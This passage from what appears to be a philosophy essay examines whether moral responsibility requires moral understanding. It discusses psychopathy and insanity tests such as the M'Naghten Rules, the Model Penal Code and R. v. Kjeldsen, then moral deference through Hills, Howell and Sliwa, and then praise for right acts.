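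It seems better to give up the first premise and rely on fairness. Brink holds that responsibility requires a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Frida had that opportunity because she only needed to think about the man she was hurting, whereas JoJo could think about his prisoners at length and still reach the wrong answer. William FitzPatrick similarly replies to Rosen that people who do wrong in ignorance are blameworthy if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct their ignorance. Both answers explain why an unused ability can matter, and neither depends on what Frida was thinking. But they give no reason to deny that JoJo is cruel. They support only the more modest claim that it is wrong to hold him accountable for his cruelty, which is what Watson says about psychopaths.

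It is also unclear how fair Frida's opportunity was, since she did not choose whether the man's rights would occur to her. Russell raises the same difficulty about Rose. Stress, lack of sleep or a poor moral education might explain why she left her marking undone, just as JoJo's childhood explains his cruelty. Wallace would answer that general powers are enough. The athlete who drops an easy catch had the power to catch it, whatever explains the mistake. This answer protects ordinary blame, but it will not satisfy someone who excuses JoJo out of a general worry about bad luck.

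### The incorrigible racist

Wolf says that people also give "less than full responsibility" to the slave owners of the 1850s, whose society encouraged what they did. Critics use a slave owner of this kind, one who is incorrigibly racist, to argue against Watson.

Suppose that the slave owner keeps his promises and sits up all night with a sick neighbour, but sees no reason to spare the people he enslaves. Unlike Erik, he responds to moral reasons in much of his life, so a general test of competence is difficult to apply. Brink requires a responsible person to recognise sufficient reasons regularly and act on them. The slave owner might do this when his white neighbours' interests are at stake, but never for the people he enslaves. If responsibility depends on a fair opportunity to avoid this particular wrong, the test should be whether he can recognise the reasons against slavery. Wallace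 would probably hold him responsible because of his general powers, while allowing that his circumstances may have made the demand not to enslave people extremely difficult to grasp. Wolf also asks whether anything prevents a person from using his powers, as a lifetime of indoctrination might.

Calling the slave owner incorrigible assumes that he cannot change, but he could have failed to change because he does not want to. Legal theorists face a similar problem with impulses. Stephen Morse, whom Brink discusses, doubts that anyone can distinguish an irresistible urge from one that a person did not resist. He adds that people can resist any strong urge if the threat is great enough. But even if threats can show that someone can control his behaviour, they are a poor test of moral understanding. A heavy fine might make the slave owner treat people better without helping him see why he should.

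The way he handles arguments would be better evidence. If he reasons well about property and scripture, and reasons badly only when the conclusion would cost him money, he seems unwilling rather than unable to understand. If he forbids the people he enslaves from learning to read, he presumably believes they could learn, which is hard to reconcile with thinking of them as livestock. Neither sign is conclusive, because self-interest can distort a person's thinking without his noticing, and he may then be unable to correct it.

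According to Russell, Wolf accepts that we can't always know whether a wrongdoer could have done otherwise, and so whether he is to blame. Russell adds that a critic might say we can never know. Even the rest of the slave owner's life might not settle the question. If he frees everyone at sixty, he may have only recently become able to see that slavery is wrong, and may not have been able to at thirty. He may also have been able to see it all along, even if he dies believing in slavery.

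## Defendants who know an act is wrong but do not appreciate it

A philosopher can leave open whether a slave owner was able to see that slavery is wrong, but jurors have to reach a verdict. When a defendant pleads insanity, that verdict can depend heavily on whether knowing that his act was wrong is enough to make him criminally responsible, or whether he must also have appreciated that it was wrong.

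### Two tests of insanity

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten killed the British Prime Minister's secretary, whom he had mistaken for the Prime Minister. He had a delusion that the Tory party was persecuting him. Yannoulidis (2003), in *Mental Illness, Rationality, and Criminal Responsibility*, describes how his acquittal caused such an outcry that the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the insanity defence. Under their answers, known as the M'Naghten Rules, a defendant must show that a "disease of the mind" caused a defect of reason, and that because of this defect either

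1. he did not know the nature and quality of his act, or
2. he did not know that it was wrong.

Courts read the first branch narrowly, as covering the physical nature and consequences of an act. A man who cuts someone's throat believing he is slicing a loaf of bread meets it. Courts disagree about what "wrong" means in the second branch. English judges take it to mean legally wrong. In *Stapleton v The Queen* (1952), the High Court of Australia took it to mean wrong by the ordinary standards of reasonable people. It added that the defendant must have been able to reason about the matter "with a moderate degree of sense and composure".

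Many US states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under its test, a person is not responsible if a mental disease or defect leaves him without "substantial capacity" to appreciate the criminality of his conduct or to conform to the law. States may replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness". The drafters used "appreciate" instead of "know", and required an incapacity that was serious but not necessarily total. They also excluded any abnormality "manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct". Without this exclusion, a defendant could use a long criminal record as proof that he was ill.

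Erik, the imagined psychopath who twists a shop assistant's arm for beer money, has no defence under the M'Naghten Rules, because he knows that he is hurting her and that the law forbids it. He might have one under the Model Penal Code, if appreciating that an act is wrong includes seeing the victim's pain as a reason not to do it. His case would be weaker in a state whose version of the Code's test says "criminality" rather than "wrongfulness", because he appreciates that robbery is a crime.

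The exclusion might also rule out his defence, depending on how much weight a court gives to "only". The psychopathy checklist covers emotional traits as well as antisocial behaviour, so a psychiatrist could say that Erik's condition also shows in his emotional traits. But if her main evidence of his callousness is how he has treated people, the prosecutor could reply that this is still antisocial conduct.

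### Willgoss and Kjeldsen

Two defendants described as psychopaths took the question to the highest courts of Australia and Canada. The High Court of Australia decided the earlier case, *Willgoss v The Queen*, in 1960. Yannoulidis cites it as authority for the rule that "nature and quality" refers to the physical side of an act, not its moral aspects. On this reading, a defendant does not satisfy the first branch by showing that he had no feeling for his victim.

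The Canadian insanity defence looked more promising because it already contained the word "appreciate". Gannage (1981) quotes the section of the Criminal Code then in force, under which a person was insane if natural imbecility or disease of the mind made him "incapable of appreciating the nature and quality of an act" or of "knowing" that it was wrong.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Kjeldsen* (1981) concerned a man who had raped a taxi driver and then killed her with a rock. He admitted the killing. According to the medical evidence, he was a psychopath who understood that hitting her with the rock would kill her but had "inappropriate psychological responses" to what he did. The judge told the jury that psychopathy was a disease of the mind, and the jury convicted him of first-degree murder. The Alberta Court of Appeal, in *R. v. Kjeldsen* (1980), rejected the defendant's insanity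 argument but reduced the conviction to second-degree murder because the judge had not properly explained the difference between the two degrees.

The Supreme Court dismissed his further appeal. Justice McIntyre, who gave the judgment, held that a person appreciates the nature and quality of an act if he is aware of its physical nature and consequences. Kjeldsen had been aware of both, so his lack of a normal emotional response made no difference. The court also held that the judge had been right to treat psychopathy as a disease of the mind. Kjeldsen's disorder therefore qualified for the defence, but it had not caused the incapacity that the defence also requires.

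The ruling in *Kjeldsen* did not settle what it takes to appreciate that an act is wrong, because Canadian law did not require defendants to appreciate this. In the Canadian section, "appreciating" applies to the nature and quality of the act, while "knowing" applies to its being wrong. In the Model Penal Code, "appreciate" can apply to wrongfulness.

Limiting the consequences to physical ones is also questionable, because a victim's terror is as much a consequence of an attack as her injuries are. The rapist who did not find fear unpleasant may have foreseen every injury but missed much of what made the attack terrible. This argument would have been weaker for Kjeldsen, since he knew that the woman would die.

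### A secure hospital instead of a prison

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or apply a similar doctrine. He points out that many jurisdictions distinguish appreciating that an act is wrong from knowing it, but their statutes and case law don't clearly define appreciation. He proposes to define it by implicit moral attitudes, the automatic reactions to words like "murder" that he thinks psychopaths lack.

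He restricts the argument to core prohibitions, such as those against murder and serious assault. People without psychopathy may not share any automatic reaction to morally controversial acts either.

Sinnott-Armstrong says that releasing psychopaths would be disastrous. He would instead confine them in secure, specialised institutions that try to manage and treat them. He thinks intensive behavioural programmes developed by Michael Caldwell show some promise in reducing harm, even if they do not cure anyone. Moving psychopaths out of ordinary prisons would protect guards and other inmates, and it might allow shorter sentences for the remaining offenders, who are less dangerous in the long term.

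The proposal fits a statute that requires a defendant to appreciate wrongfulness, but not the M'Naghten Rules or the Canadian section. Even under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must lack substantial *capacity* to appreciate wrongfulness. A missing automatic reaction is weak evidence of such incapacity, as the homicide detective's case suggests.

Another problem is that an insanity verdict can lead to indefinite detention, as Yannoulidis notes. Frida, the robber who can recognise moral reasons, might serve two years and go home, while Erik, whom Sinnott-Armstrong considers less accountable, might never be released. Sinnott-Armstrong could say that Erik's confinement is restraint and not punishment, a distinction he accepts in replying to a reader. But Erik would still lose his freedom, and for longer than Frida. To treat Erik fairly, the proposal needs either a limit on how long he can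 be held or good evidence, reviewed regularly, that he is still dangerous.

### Excusing people for being bad

Maibom thinks that psychopaths have enough empathy and practical reason for deep moral understanding, and she concludes that they are sane under the M'Naghten Rules. She accepts that there is a good case that they lack "substantial capacity" under the Model Penal Code, but argues that the law should not excuse them even if they do.

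Her main reason is that psychopathy is essentially a moral disorder. She counts 15 of the checklist's 20 items as moral problems, and calls this conservative because it leaves out impulsivity and poor behavioural control. The remaining three items are proneness to boredom, shallow emotions and a lack of realistic long-term goals.

Psychopaths differ from the defendants for whom the insanity defence seems designed. A man who kills his neighbour under the delusion that the neighbour is about to murder him is wrong about the facts, but may have ordinary values. A psychopath who kills for money has the facts right but, on Maibom's account, lacks values. Excusing him would mean excusing him for being bad, which she thinks would go against the entire system of law. She adds that psychopaths nearly always commit murder as a means to something else, which suggests that they can control what they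 do.

As a general principle, this seems too strong. A blind man who fails to notice a drowning swimmer is excused by his blindness. If a psychopath really cannot see other people's interests as reasons, that inability would likewise excuse him, even though it also makes him a bad person. Yannoulidis says that we do not blame people for having the character they have, but we do blame them for acting in character because we assume that ordinary people can keep the worse parts of it in check. Whether a psychopath can do so is the question in dispute.

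Maibom's argument works much better against excusing people because of a diagnosis. If the evidence that a man cannot care about others is that he never has, then the more callous he is, the better his excuse. A robber would be sent to hospital instead of prison only if he had no scruples at all. The Model Penal Code excludes disorders that show themselves only in antisocial conduct, apparently because of a similar worry.

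To avoid this, a court would need evidence of incapacity other than the defendant's misdeeds. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* argues that anyone who can govern himself rationally can also understand and act on moral considerations, so a man who could not grasp them would have wider defects of reasoning. A court could look for these defects in how he handled his money, work and plans. However, a sentimentalist would expect some psychopaths to plan well and still be unable to grasp moral reasons, and this test would wrongly convict them.

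Blaming someone is compatible with confining him to protect others. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who compared a psychopathic patient to someone colour-blind, later regretted giving the impression that he thought psychopaths were blameless. He came to think that a person could have a defect serious enough to justify restraining him and still be guilty.

### Why a court might settle for less

Even if it is morally fair to blame only people with deep understanding, legislators and judges have reasons to require less for a conviction, one of which is deterrence. Erik would let go of the assistant if he saw a police officer, so the threat of prison can influence him even though her pain cannot. For the threat to work, he needs to know only that the law forbids what he is doing and what may happen if he does it.

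*The Virtues of M'Naghten* quotes a letter by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who imagined speaking to a man he was about to have executed. Holmes would tell the man that he could think of himself as a soldier dying for his country, but that "the law must keep its promises". The comparison with a soldier is candid, since it implies that the man dies for other people's benefit. Holmes's argument gives a reason to carry out threats, but it does not show that the man deserves to die.

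Yannoulidis would put a similarly modest requirement into the test itself. He would excuse a defendant whose mental impairment left him unable to think of the reasons people are expected to regard as sufficient for not committing the offence. He lists three such reasons, which are that the conduct is prohibited, that the offender risks punishment without an advantage to outweigh it, and that the offender is able to choose. He does not include the victim's pain. Erik can think of all three, so he would have no defence.

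Shallow understanding is also easier to prove. A man who hides a body and lies to the police almost certainly knows that he has broken the law. Finding out whether he grasped why killing was wrong is much harder. Psychological experiments are of limited help, because they mostly measure differences between group averages, which may reveal little about one defendant.

A defendant would also find psychopathy easier to fake than a delusion, because he would only have to seem not to care, rather than keep a false story consistent. Pathological lying is a sign of psychopathy, so an examiner who caught him lying might even count it towards the diagnosis. Clinicians guard against faking by checking records that go back to childhood. Tests of automatic reactions might also help, but researchers have mainly worried about prisoners who want to look more moral than they are, whereas this defendant would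 want to look less moral.

A separate question is who should benefit from doubt. Prosecutors normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but in some jurisdictions a "presumption of sanity" requires the defendant to prove that he was probably insane. As *Legal Responsibility* explains, the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed in 2013 that a defendant should only have to produce some evidence of incapacity. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the capacities required for responsibility.

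The chapter supports this proposal. It argues that a diagnosis of psychopathy should not be enough to excuse a defendant, but that a diagnosis together with an individual assessment might be. It would also give defendants the benefit of any doubt about sentimentalism. That goes too far, because some philosophers have serious arguments that nobody is ever responsible for anything, and if reasonable doubt about a philosophical theory were enough to acquit, courts could hardly convict anyone. Uncertainty about what a particular defendant could understand is a better reason for caution.

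Public protection has also shaped the law. When judges decide whether a condition is a disease of the mind, some ask whether it is likely to recur. Yannoulidis thinks they are in effect asking whether the defendant will be dangerous if freed. He objects that this confuses whether the defendant was responsible for the act with what to do about him in future.

Convicting psychopaths may not be the best way to protect the public. A prison sentence often has a fixed end, while a hospital may be able to hold a dangerous patient for longer. But the hospital may have to release him if his doctors decide that he is not mentally ill. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not keep a man confined after an insanity acquittal merely because he had an antisocial personality and might be dangerous. Under Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal, a state would have to treat psychopathy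 as a mental illness after the trial as well as during it.

### The law in 2026

English courts still use the M'Naghten Rules. The Law Commission's proposed defence would let jurors consider whether a defendant had the capacity to understand that his conduct was morally wrong, which would give a psychopath more grounds for argument.

Australian judges already consider more than whether a defendant knew the law. In *Steven Flynn v KW*, the Northern Territory's Local Court applied the test from *R v Porter* (1933) (Lowndes 2018). Under that test, a defendant may be excused if he could not think rationally about the reasons that, to ordinary people, make his act right or wrong. Anna, the nurse who has memorised a list of forbidden acts, might struggle to do this. Clara, who understands the reasons but does not care about them, could do it easily. Erik could too, if he can think about other people's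 moral reasons as an anthropologist thinks about the rules of a foreign society.

Glancy and Bradford explain in *Canadian Landmark Case* that Canada's Supreme Court struck down the old insanity law in *Regina v. Swain* and Parliament replaced it. The new section kept the distinction between appreciating what one is doing and knowing that it is wrong. A 2024 annotated edition of the Criminal Code still cited *Kjeldsen* on the meaning of "appreciate".

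The meaning of "wrong" has changed more. In *R. v. Chaulk* (1990), the defendants argued before the Supreme Court of Canada that it meant morally wrong and not merely illegal. The majority agreed, but held that society's morality was the standard, not the defendant's own. Under that standard, a psychopath who knows that other people condemn murder knows that it is wrong.

Provincial courts have remained unsure how to apply this branch, according to Curry and Quinn (2026) in *The Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies the Interpretation of the Insanity Defense*. Curry and Quinn think the Supreme Court's recent decision in *R v. Bharwani* clarifies how to apply it. But the clarification comes from a dissenting opinion supported by three judges, so lower courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

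Since 1984, the US federal insanity test has required defendants to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a severe mental disease or defect left them unable to appreciate the nature and quality, or the wrongfulness, of their acts. State laws vary, and in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a state to excuse defendants whose mental illness prevented them from recognising that their crimes were morally wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal could therefore succeed in one state while a neighbouring state convicted the same defendant without considering whether he understood that his act was immoral.

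## The person who takes a moral verdict on trust

An illness leaves some defendants knowing that an act is wrong without grasping why. Healthy adults can end up in a similar position through moral deference, which is accepting a moral verdict because a trusted source gives it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

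Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting someone else's word, so if the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers still find it odd for an adult to settle a moral question this way, though nobody would mind if Eleanor had relied on her friend to tell her whether animals can suffer. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen uses "pessimists" for those who think moral deference is problematic and "optimists" for those who defend it.

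### What Eleanor cannot do

Suppose that eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer for a pleasure people could do without. Eleanor has no view about why it is wrong, so she does not meet Hills's definition of understanding, which requires her to judge correctly what the reason is. She has some of the six abilities. She could probably follow her friend's explanation if she asked for one, and if someone described the farms to her, she might conclude for herself that eating meat is wrong. But she cannot explain the verdict in her own words or give the reason for it.

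She also has trouble when the facts change. At a dinner party, her host serves meat grown from cells in a laboratory. The next morning, a café offers her eggs from hens kept in cramped cages. Her verdict seems to forbid the meat and doesn't cover the eggs, although animal suffering is a reason to avoid only the eggs. Her friend might instead have been thinking of farming's effect on the climate, in which case it may matter a great deal whether the meat is beef or chicken. Eleanor doesn't know which reason is the right one, so she would have to ring her friend each time.

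The friend could have told Eleanor the reason at the start. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out that if I tell you an act is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn both that it is wrong and why. Hills would reply that understanding takes practice, so Eleanor, like Bruno, would be able to recite the reason but not apply it to new facts.

Hills seems right that a person with no practice would gain little from hearing the reason. But Eleanor has years of practice in weighing suffering against pleasure. Once she hears that the animals' suffering is what matters, she can probably work out for herself what to say about the eggs. She also doesn't need to know everything that bears on the question. *Idealization in Moral Understanding: Grasping Less but Acting Better* compares moral understanding with scientific understanding, where idealisations are common.

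Sliwa's own account, which defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, gives a slightly different result. Eleanor may have this ability in general and still not know enough about why eating meat is wrong. But according to *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, Sliwa's account also counts a gut feeling that something is wrong as moral understanding. If Eleanor had seen a slaughterhouse and felt that it was wrong, she would have had some understanding without asking anyone, though she might still have been puzzled by the laboratory meat.

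### Why knowledge might not be enough

Hills gives three reasons for caring about understanding as well as knowledge. One is practical: people who understand a verdict can make correct judgements in other circumstances. Another concerns moral worth. Applied to Eleanor, the argument is:

1. A right act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. What makes it right to refuse a steak is the suffering involved in producing it.
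3. Eleanor refuses the steak because her friend said that eating meat is wrong.
4. Her refusal is therefore right but has no moral worth.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, disputes the third step. Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally's attitude is more natural. Eleanor could be like Sally. She would have learned from her friend that eating meat is wrong, but her reason for refusing the steak would be that eating meat is wrong.

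This does not fully answer Hills, because the animals' suffering still plays no part in Eleanor's decision. Whether she deserves credit then depends on whether an act's being right can itself be a good reason to do it. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) holds that it can.

The third reason is about character. Hills thinks a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly, not through other people's judgements. In a passage quoted in Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, she calls such a person "her own moral compass", whereas someone like Eleanor only has access to one. A virtuous person may still ask for advice and talk a problem through, because she uses her understanding when she does.

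Hills thinks moral deference is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. She compares it to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to do the same. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

### Google Maps and Google Morals

Howell uses Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with depending on it. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions. Depending on Google Morals seems worse, even if it is always right.

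Howell argues that the difficulty of knowing which moral advisers to trust cannot fully explain the unease, because it remains when we suppose that the app is known to be reliable. He also describes a person with amnesia who learns what he used to believe. If he learns that he thought his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again, but if he learns that he thought abortion was wrong, it seems odd to adopt that belief just because he once held it. Yet he has no special reason to suspect his past self of lying or incompetence.

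Howell thinks a lack of understanding is part of the explanation, but not all of it. He imagines several people to show this:

- Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and then works out everything else brilliantly.
- Alastair has strong intuitions and a carefully reasoned moral theory, but a subtle mistake has led him to false conclusions.
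- Ursula cannot explain her moral judgements well or follow sophisticated explanations. But she reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings about it.

Howell counts Urkel as having understanding, and Alastair and Ursula as lacking it. Yet Urkel, unlike the other two, seems to have much the same fault as people who defer. Urkel may not understand, though, because he has no idea why pain is bad. Howell replies that people with intuitions may be no better off, since many of them can only insist that pain is bad. Ursula is a more convincing example than Urkel. Like the woman in Sliwa's later paper who cannot say why reading her diary is a betrayal, she seems to have a great deal that matters despite being inarticulate.

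In Howell's view, Urkel's moral beliefs lack a connection to the rest of his character. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give and is glad when she does, and these attitudes strengthen one another. Someone who learns from an app that he should give may feel only the loss of the money. Howell compares him to someone who hears from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. He may then know that it is great but still not want to listen to it. A belief he holds on trust may also be isolated from his other beliefs, so that he fails to notice when they conflict.

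This explains the contrast with maps, since a person who follows directions to a restaurant does not need to feel anything about the streets. It also explains why some kinds of deference seem worse than others. Someone who asks a priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if they were good parents may already care about both honesty and their feelings, and need only help weighing them. Someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad seems to lack a concern that other people have.

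Hills objects that other ways of forming moral beliefs can leave them just as isolated. A person can simply see that helping the needy is right and not care much about it. A verdict accepted on trust can also fit well with what someone already believes, and be a first step towards caring about it. These are good replies to the claim that a single act of deference does harm. Eleanor may be fond of animals, and her friend's answer might make her think about them more. Howell's worry applies better to a person who asks the app about everything. But he doesn't say that this person should stop deferring, because he faults the agent rather than the act, and he thinks sociopaths should often defer.

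### Ordinary moral advice

Sliwa thinks unusual examples have misled pessimists. In one of her own examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents have offered less than half the cost. The couple ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to seek more from Tom's parents, who are richer. In another, a journalist going to a dangerous region asks a friend whether avoiding her family's questions about the trip would be lying. Neither case seems troubling, and Sliwa concludes that nothing is wrong with moral testimony in general.

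Hills distinguishes advice, which a person thinks over critically before accepting, from testimony, which she simply believes. Sliwa replies that critical thinking does not distinguish the two. People often think critically about testimony on other subjects. For example, a patient should not just believe a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. And people sometimes take moral advice because they want to stop deliberating.

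Sliwa has another explanation for the troubling cases. Sam sees a child drowning and rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is disturbing that he needs to ask, but since he does, ringing a reliable friend is better than guessing. Eleanor's ignorance is not shocking in this way, because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat. Her mistake, according to Sliwa, is to rely on one friend's word about a controversial question when another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Picking one expert to believe about a disputed Monet would be just as unreasonable.

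If Sliwa is right, Eleanor may not even know that eating meat is wrong. But we can change the example so that Eleanor has excellent evidence that her friend is right about this question. Howell thinks deferring to a real expert would seem no less suspect, even if the person deferring had never heard of the disagreement. This suggests controversy explains only part of the unease.

The wedding is a better test, because it involves neither shocking ignorance nor much controversy. Suppose the friend says only, "Yes, that's fair." When Tom's mother asks why Tom's parents should pay more than Sara's, the couple have nothing to tell her. They were sensible to ask their friend, but they still lack something that Hills values, though the lack is minor. Hills's and Sliwa's views are closer than they look, because Sliwa accepts that a perfect moral agent would not need testimony. She thinks it would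 be silly for the rest of us to act as if we were perfect.

### Deferring because of one's own bias

Some people defer because they know they are biased. In another of Sliwa's examples, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They say they are only teasing. Susan suspects she is making excuses for them, so she asks someone else, who (let us suppose) tells her it is bullying. Susan believes this and steps in.

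Susan may have all six of Hills's abilities when it comes to bullying. She can explain why it is wrong, and would recognise it at once among strangers. She needs advice because her loyalty is stopping her from using these abilities properly, not because she lacks them.

Telling Susan to think harder would be bad advice, since she would be thinking with the same bias. Sliwa adds that further reflection could let her talk herself out of an unwelcome answer. Hills can agree that Susan should defer, because she makes an exception for people with good reason to distrust their own judgement. Howell's account also makes Susan's deference look fairly harmless. Her friend is applying values that Susan already has, and by asking, Susan shows that she cares about getting it right.

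Karen Jones describes a more difficult case, which Hills discusses. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism, but notices only the most obvious instances. When the women he lives with call some men sexist, he often cannot see their reasons or why those reasons count. Unlike Susan, he lacks some of the abilities themselves. Jones thinks he should accept what the women tell him, and neither Hills nor Sliwa disagrees. Sliwa's view explains why this is wise, but on Hills's view Peter should not be satisfied with it, because the women may not be there the next time he meets a man like this.

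Bias can also affect whom Susan asks for advice. She might choose the classmate most likely to say it is only teasing. She can reduce this risk by choosing someone who is not close to her friends, before she knows what that person thinks.

### Acting wrongly on trusted advice

Trusted advisers are sometimes wrong, and Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, denies that false moral beliefs excuse the people who act on them in the way that false beliefs about the facts do. She describes Anne, who puts poison in Bill's coffee because she believes, with no reason for doubt, that it is sugar. Anne is not to blame. Dawn was brought up to believe that lying is never permissible. Her friend is hiding upstairs from a man who wants to beat him up, and when the man asks whether he is there, Dawn says yes. Unlike Anne, she knows what she is doing. Harman thinks the friend's resentment is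 warranted, because Dawn doesn't care enough about protecting him.

Harman also thinks that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, and she points out that this makes trouble for her view:

1. If moral testimony can give people knowledge, it can also give them justified but false moral beliefs.
2. Nobody is to blame for acting on a justified moral belief, if she formed it responsibly.
3. So if moral testimony can give people knowledge, false moral beliefs can excuse them.

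Harman tentatively rejects the first premise. Whether a belief is justified depends on all of a person's evidence, and she thinks ordinary life always provides enough evidence against false moral claims. Everyone knows what pain is like, for example, and so has evidence that other people's pain matters. True moral testimony can therefore give knowledge, but false testimony is never enough to justify a belief.

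This is plausible about Dawn. She knew that her friend would be hurt, and her upbringing should not have outweighed that, just as the doctor's word should not outweigh what his patient knows about cyanide. It is less plausible when the reasons are finely balanced. In another of Harman's examples, Kevin asks an experienced colleague, Lois, whether to fail a student whose troubles at home have kept him from finishing his main paper. Lois correctly says that it would be wrong to fail him. Suppose instead that she had mistakenly told Kevin to do it. Kevin knows from experience that the student's troubles matter, but he is unsure whether they matter enough to justify treating this student differently from the others. Harman says that the evidence can be available without being easy to see, but it is hard to believe that everyone has enough of it to settle every question like this.

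Harman's own account of blame may excuse Kevin even if his belief was unjustified. She holds that people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what matters. Kevin might care a great deal about the student and still weigh the reasons wrongly. Field (2021) similarly argues in *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* that failing to respond to a moral reason does not always show a lack of regard. Gideon Rosen, whose view Harman criticises in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (2011), would excuse both Kevin and Dawn unless they were to blame for their ignorance.

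Kevin is clearly less to blame than a lecturer who understands why the student deserves more time but fails him to avoid the paperwork. If Lois had lied because she disliked the student, much of the blame would shift to her. Howell notes that people are reluctant to blame someone fully when an adviser has deliberately misled him. But asking for advice is not in itself an excuse. Sliwa describes a woman who takes every hard decision to her mother so that she can blame her mother if it goes wrong. This woman is not trying to find out what is right, and it would be strange if consulting her mother excused her.

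### Ignoring correct advice

Now suppose Eleanor believes her friend and orders a steak anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a proposed requirement that a blameworthy person be aware of the moral significance of what she is doing. Eleanor meets this requirement if knowing that an act is wrong is enough. She is clearly blameworthy even on Rosen's strict view, because she acts against her own judgement.

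Another diner who orders the same steak, fully aware of how the animal suffered and why that counts against eating it, shows that he cares little about the suffering. Eleanor's order shows that she is willing to do what she believes is wrong, but it tells us less about her attitude to animals. It seems fair to think somewhat worse of the other diner. Still, Eleanor has little excuse, because she could have asked her friend for the reason and would probably have understood it.

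Eleanor might instead refuse to believe her friend because she thinks adults should make up their own minds. Sliwa thinks a person is to blame for rejecting moral testimony she regards as reliable, and more so if she does it to earn full moral credit for her act. This seems right when the mistake would harm someone else. If Susan ignores the warning about bullying because she wants to work it out for herself, the new girl has to put up with the pranks in the meantime.

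Erik, the psychopath who robs a shop for beer money, could also use Google Morals. Howell allows that a psychopath could gain justified moral beliefs from it. Erik might then know, as Eleanor does, that what he is about to do is morally wrong and not merely illegal. But if he asked why, the answer would be that he is hurting the shop assistant. He already knows that, and cannot see it as a reason to stop. Those who think blame requires a fair opportunity to respond to moral reasons can therefore blame Eleanor for ignoring the verdict but excuse Erik.

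## Praise for right acts: the helpful psychopath and Huckleberry Finn

Most arguments about whether responsibility requires moral understanding concern people who do wrong. Two imagined people who do right raise the same question about praise. One is a psychopath who helps others because he enjoys seeing them happy. The other is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who protects a man escaping from slavery even though he thinks it is wrong to do so.

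### The symmetry argument

Dana Nelkin uses the helpful psychopath to support her view that Erik, who robs a shop for beer money, is not cruel. Her helpful psychopath likes beer, cigarettes and car chases, and he also likes watching other people enjoy themselves. He may like it even more when he is the cause of their enjoyment. But he has no moral understanding, and he does not treat other people's interests as reasons to do anything. As Talbert presents it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

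1. A person is kind only if she does something for someone else's sake.
2. The helpful psychopath does nothing for anyone else's sake, because he cannot see other people's interests as reasons.
3. He is therefore not kind, however much good he does.
4. Kindness and cruelty are symmetrical, so if kindness requires the ability to see other people's interests as reasons, cruelty requires it too.
5. The harmful psychopath lacks this ability, so he is not cruel, even if he enjoys hurting people.

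Talbert accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He thinks the beer and car chases make the helpful psychopath look worse than he needs to. We could instead imagine a man who enjoys opera and poetry, likes sharing them, and happens to be drawn to pleasures that make people's lives go well in the long run. He would resemble the people in Kant's *Groundwork* who delight in spreading joy. Kant called their acts amiable but denied that they have moral worth. Talbert grants that we want more than this from people who love us, but from a stranger it may be nearly enough, and he suspects that something like gratitude would be fitting.

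Talbert's evidence is that people still feel appreciation when a stranger who has helped them says "No need to thank me; it was my pleasure", even if they believe him. This is true, but most people take the stranger's pleasure as a sign that he cares about them. If the stranger added that a good car chase would have pleased him just as much, they would probably still be glad of his help, but less grateful for it. Talbert could accept this, because he claims only that a feeling close to gratitude can fit the helpful psychopath, just as a feeling close to resentment can fit the harmful one.

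The symmetry between kindness and cruelty is doubtful. Nelkin admits she is not sure what in cruelty would correspond to acting for someone's sake. Kindness requires a person to *use* her ability to see other people's interests as reasons. A nurse who brings a patient water only to get out of a meeting is not being kind, even if she could have done it for the patient's sake. If cruelty also required using this ability, Nelkin would have to excuse Frida, the thoughtless robber. If having the ability without using it is enough for cruelty, then kindness and cruelty have different requirements, and we can infer little about the harmful psychopath from the helpful one.

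### The honest shopkeeper

Philosophers usually discuss praise for right acts under the term "moral worth", and their standard example comes from Kant. A shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but earns no moral credit for it, because he would presumably overcharge a customer if that paid better.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly says that the shopkeeper seems to act well by accident. His reason for charging a fair price has nothing to do with what makes it right. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal, which has nothing to do with what makes the novel very good. The unreliability of the profit motive cannot be all that makes his acting well an accident. If an invisible hand made honesty profitable every time, the shopkeeper would always charge fairly and still deserve no praise.

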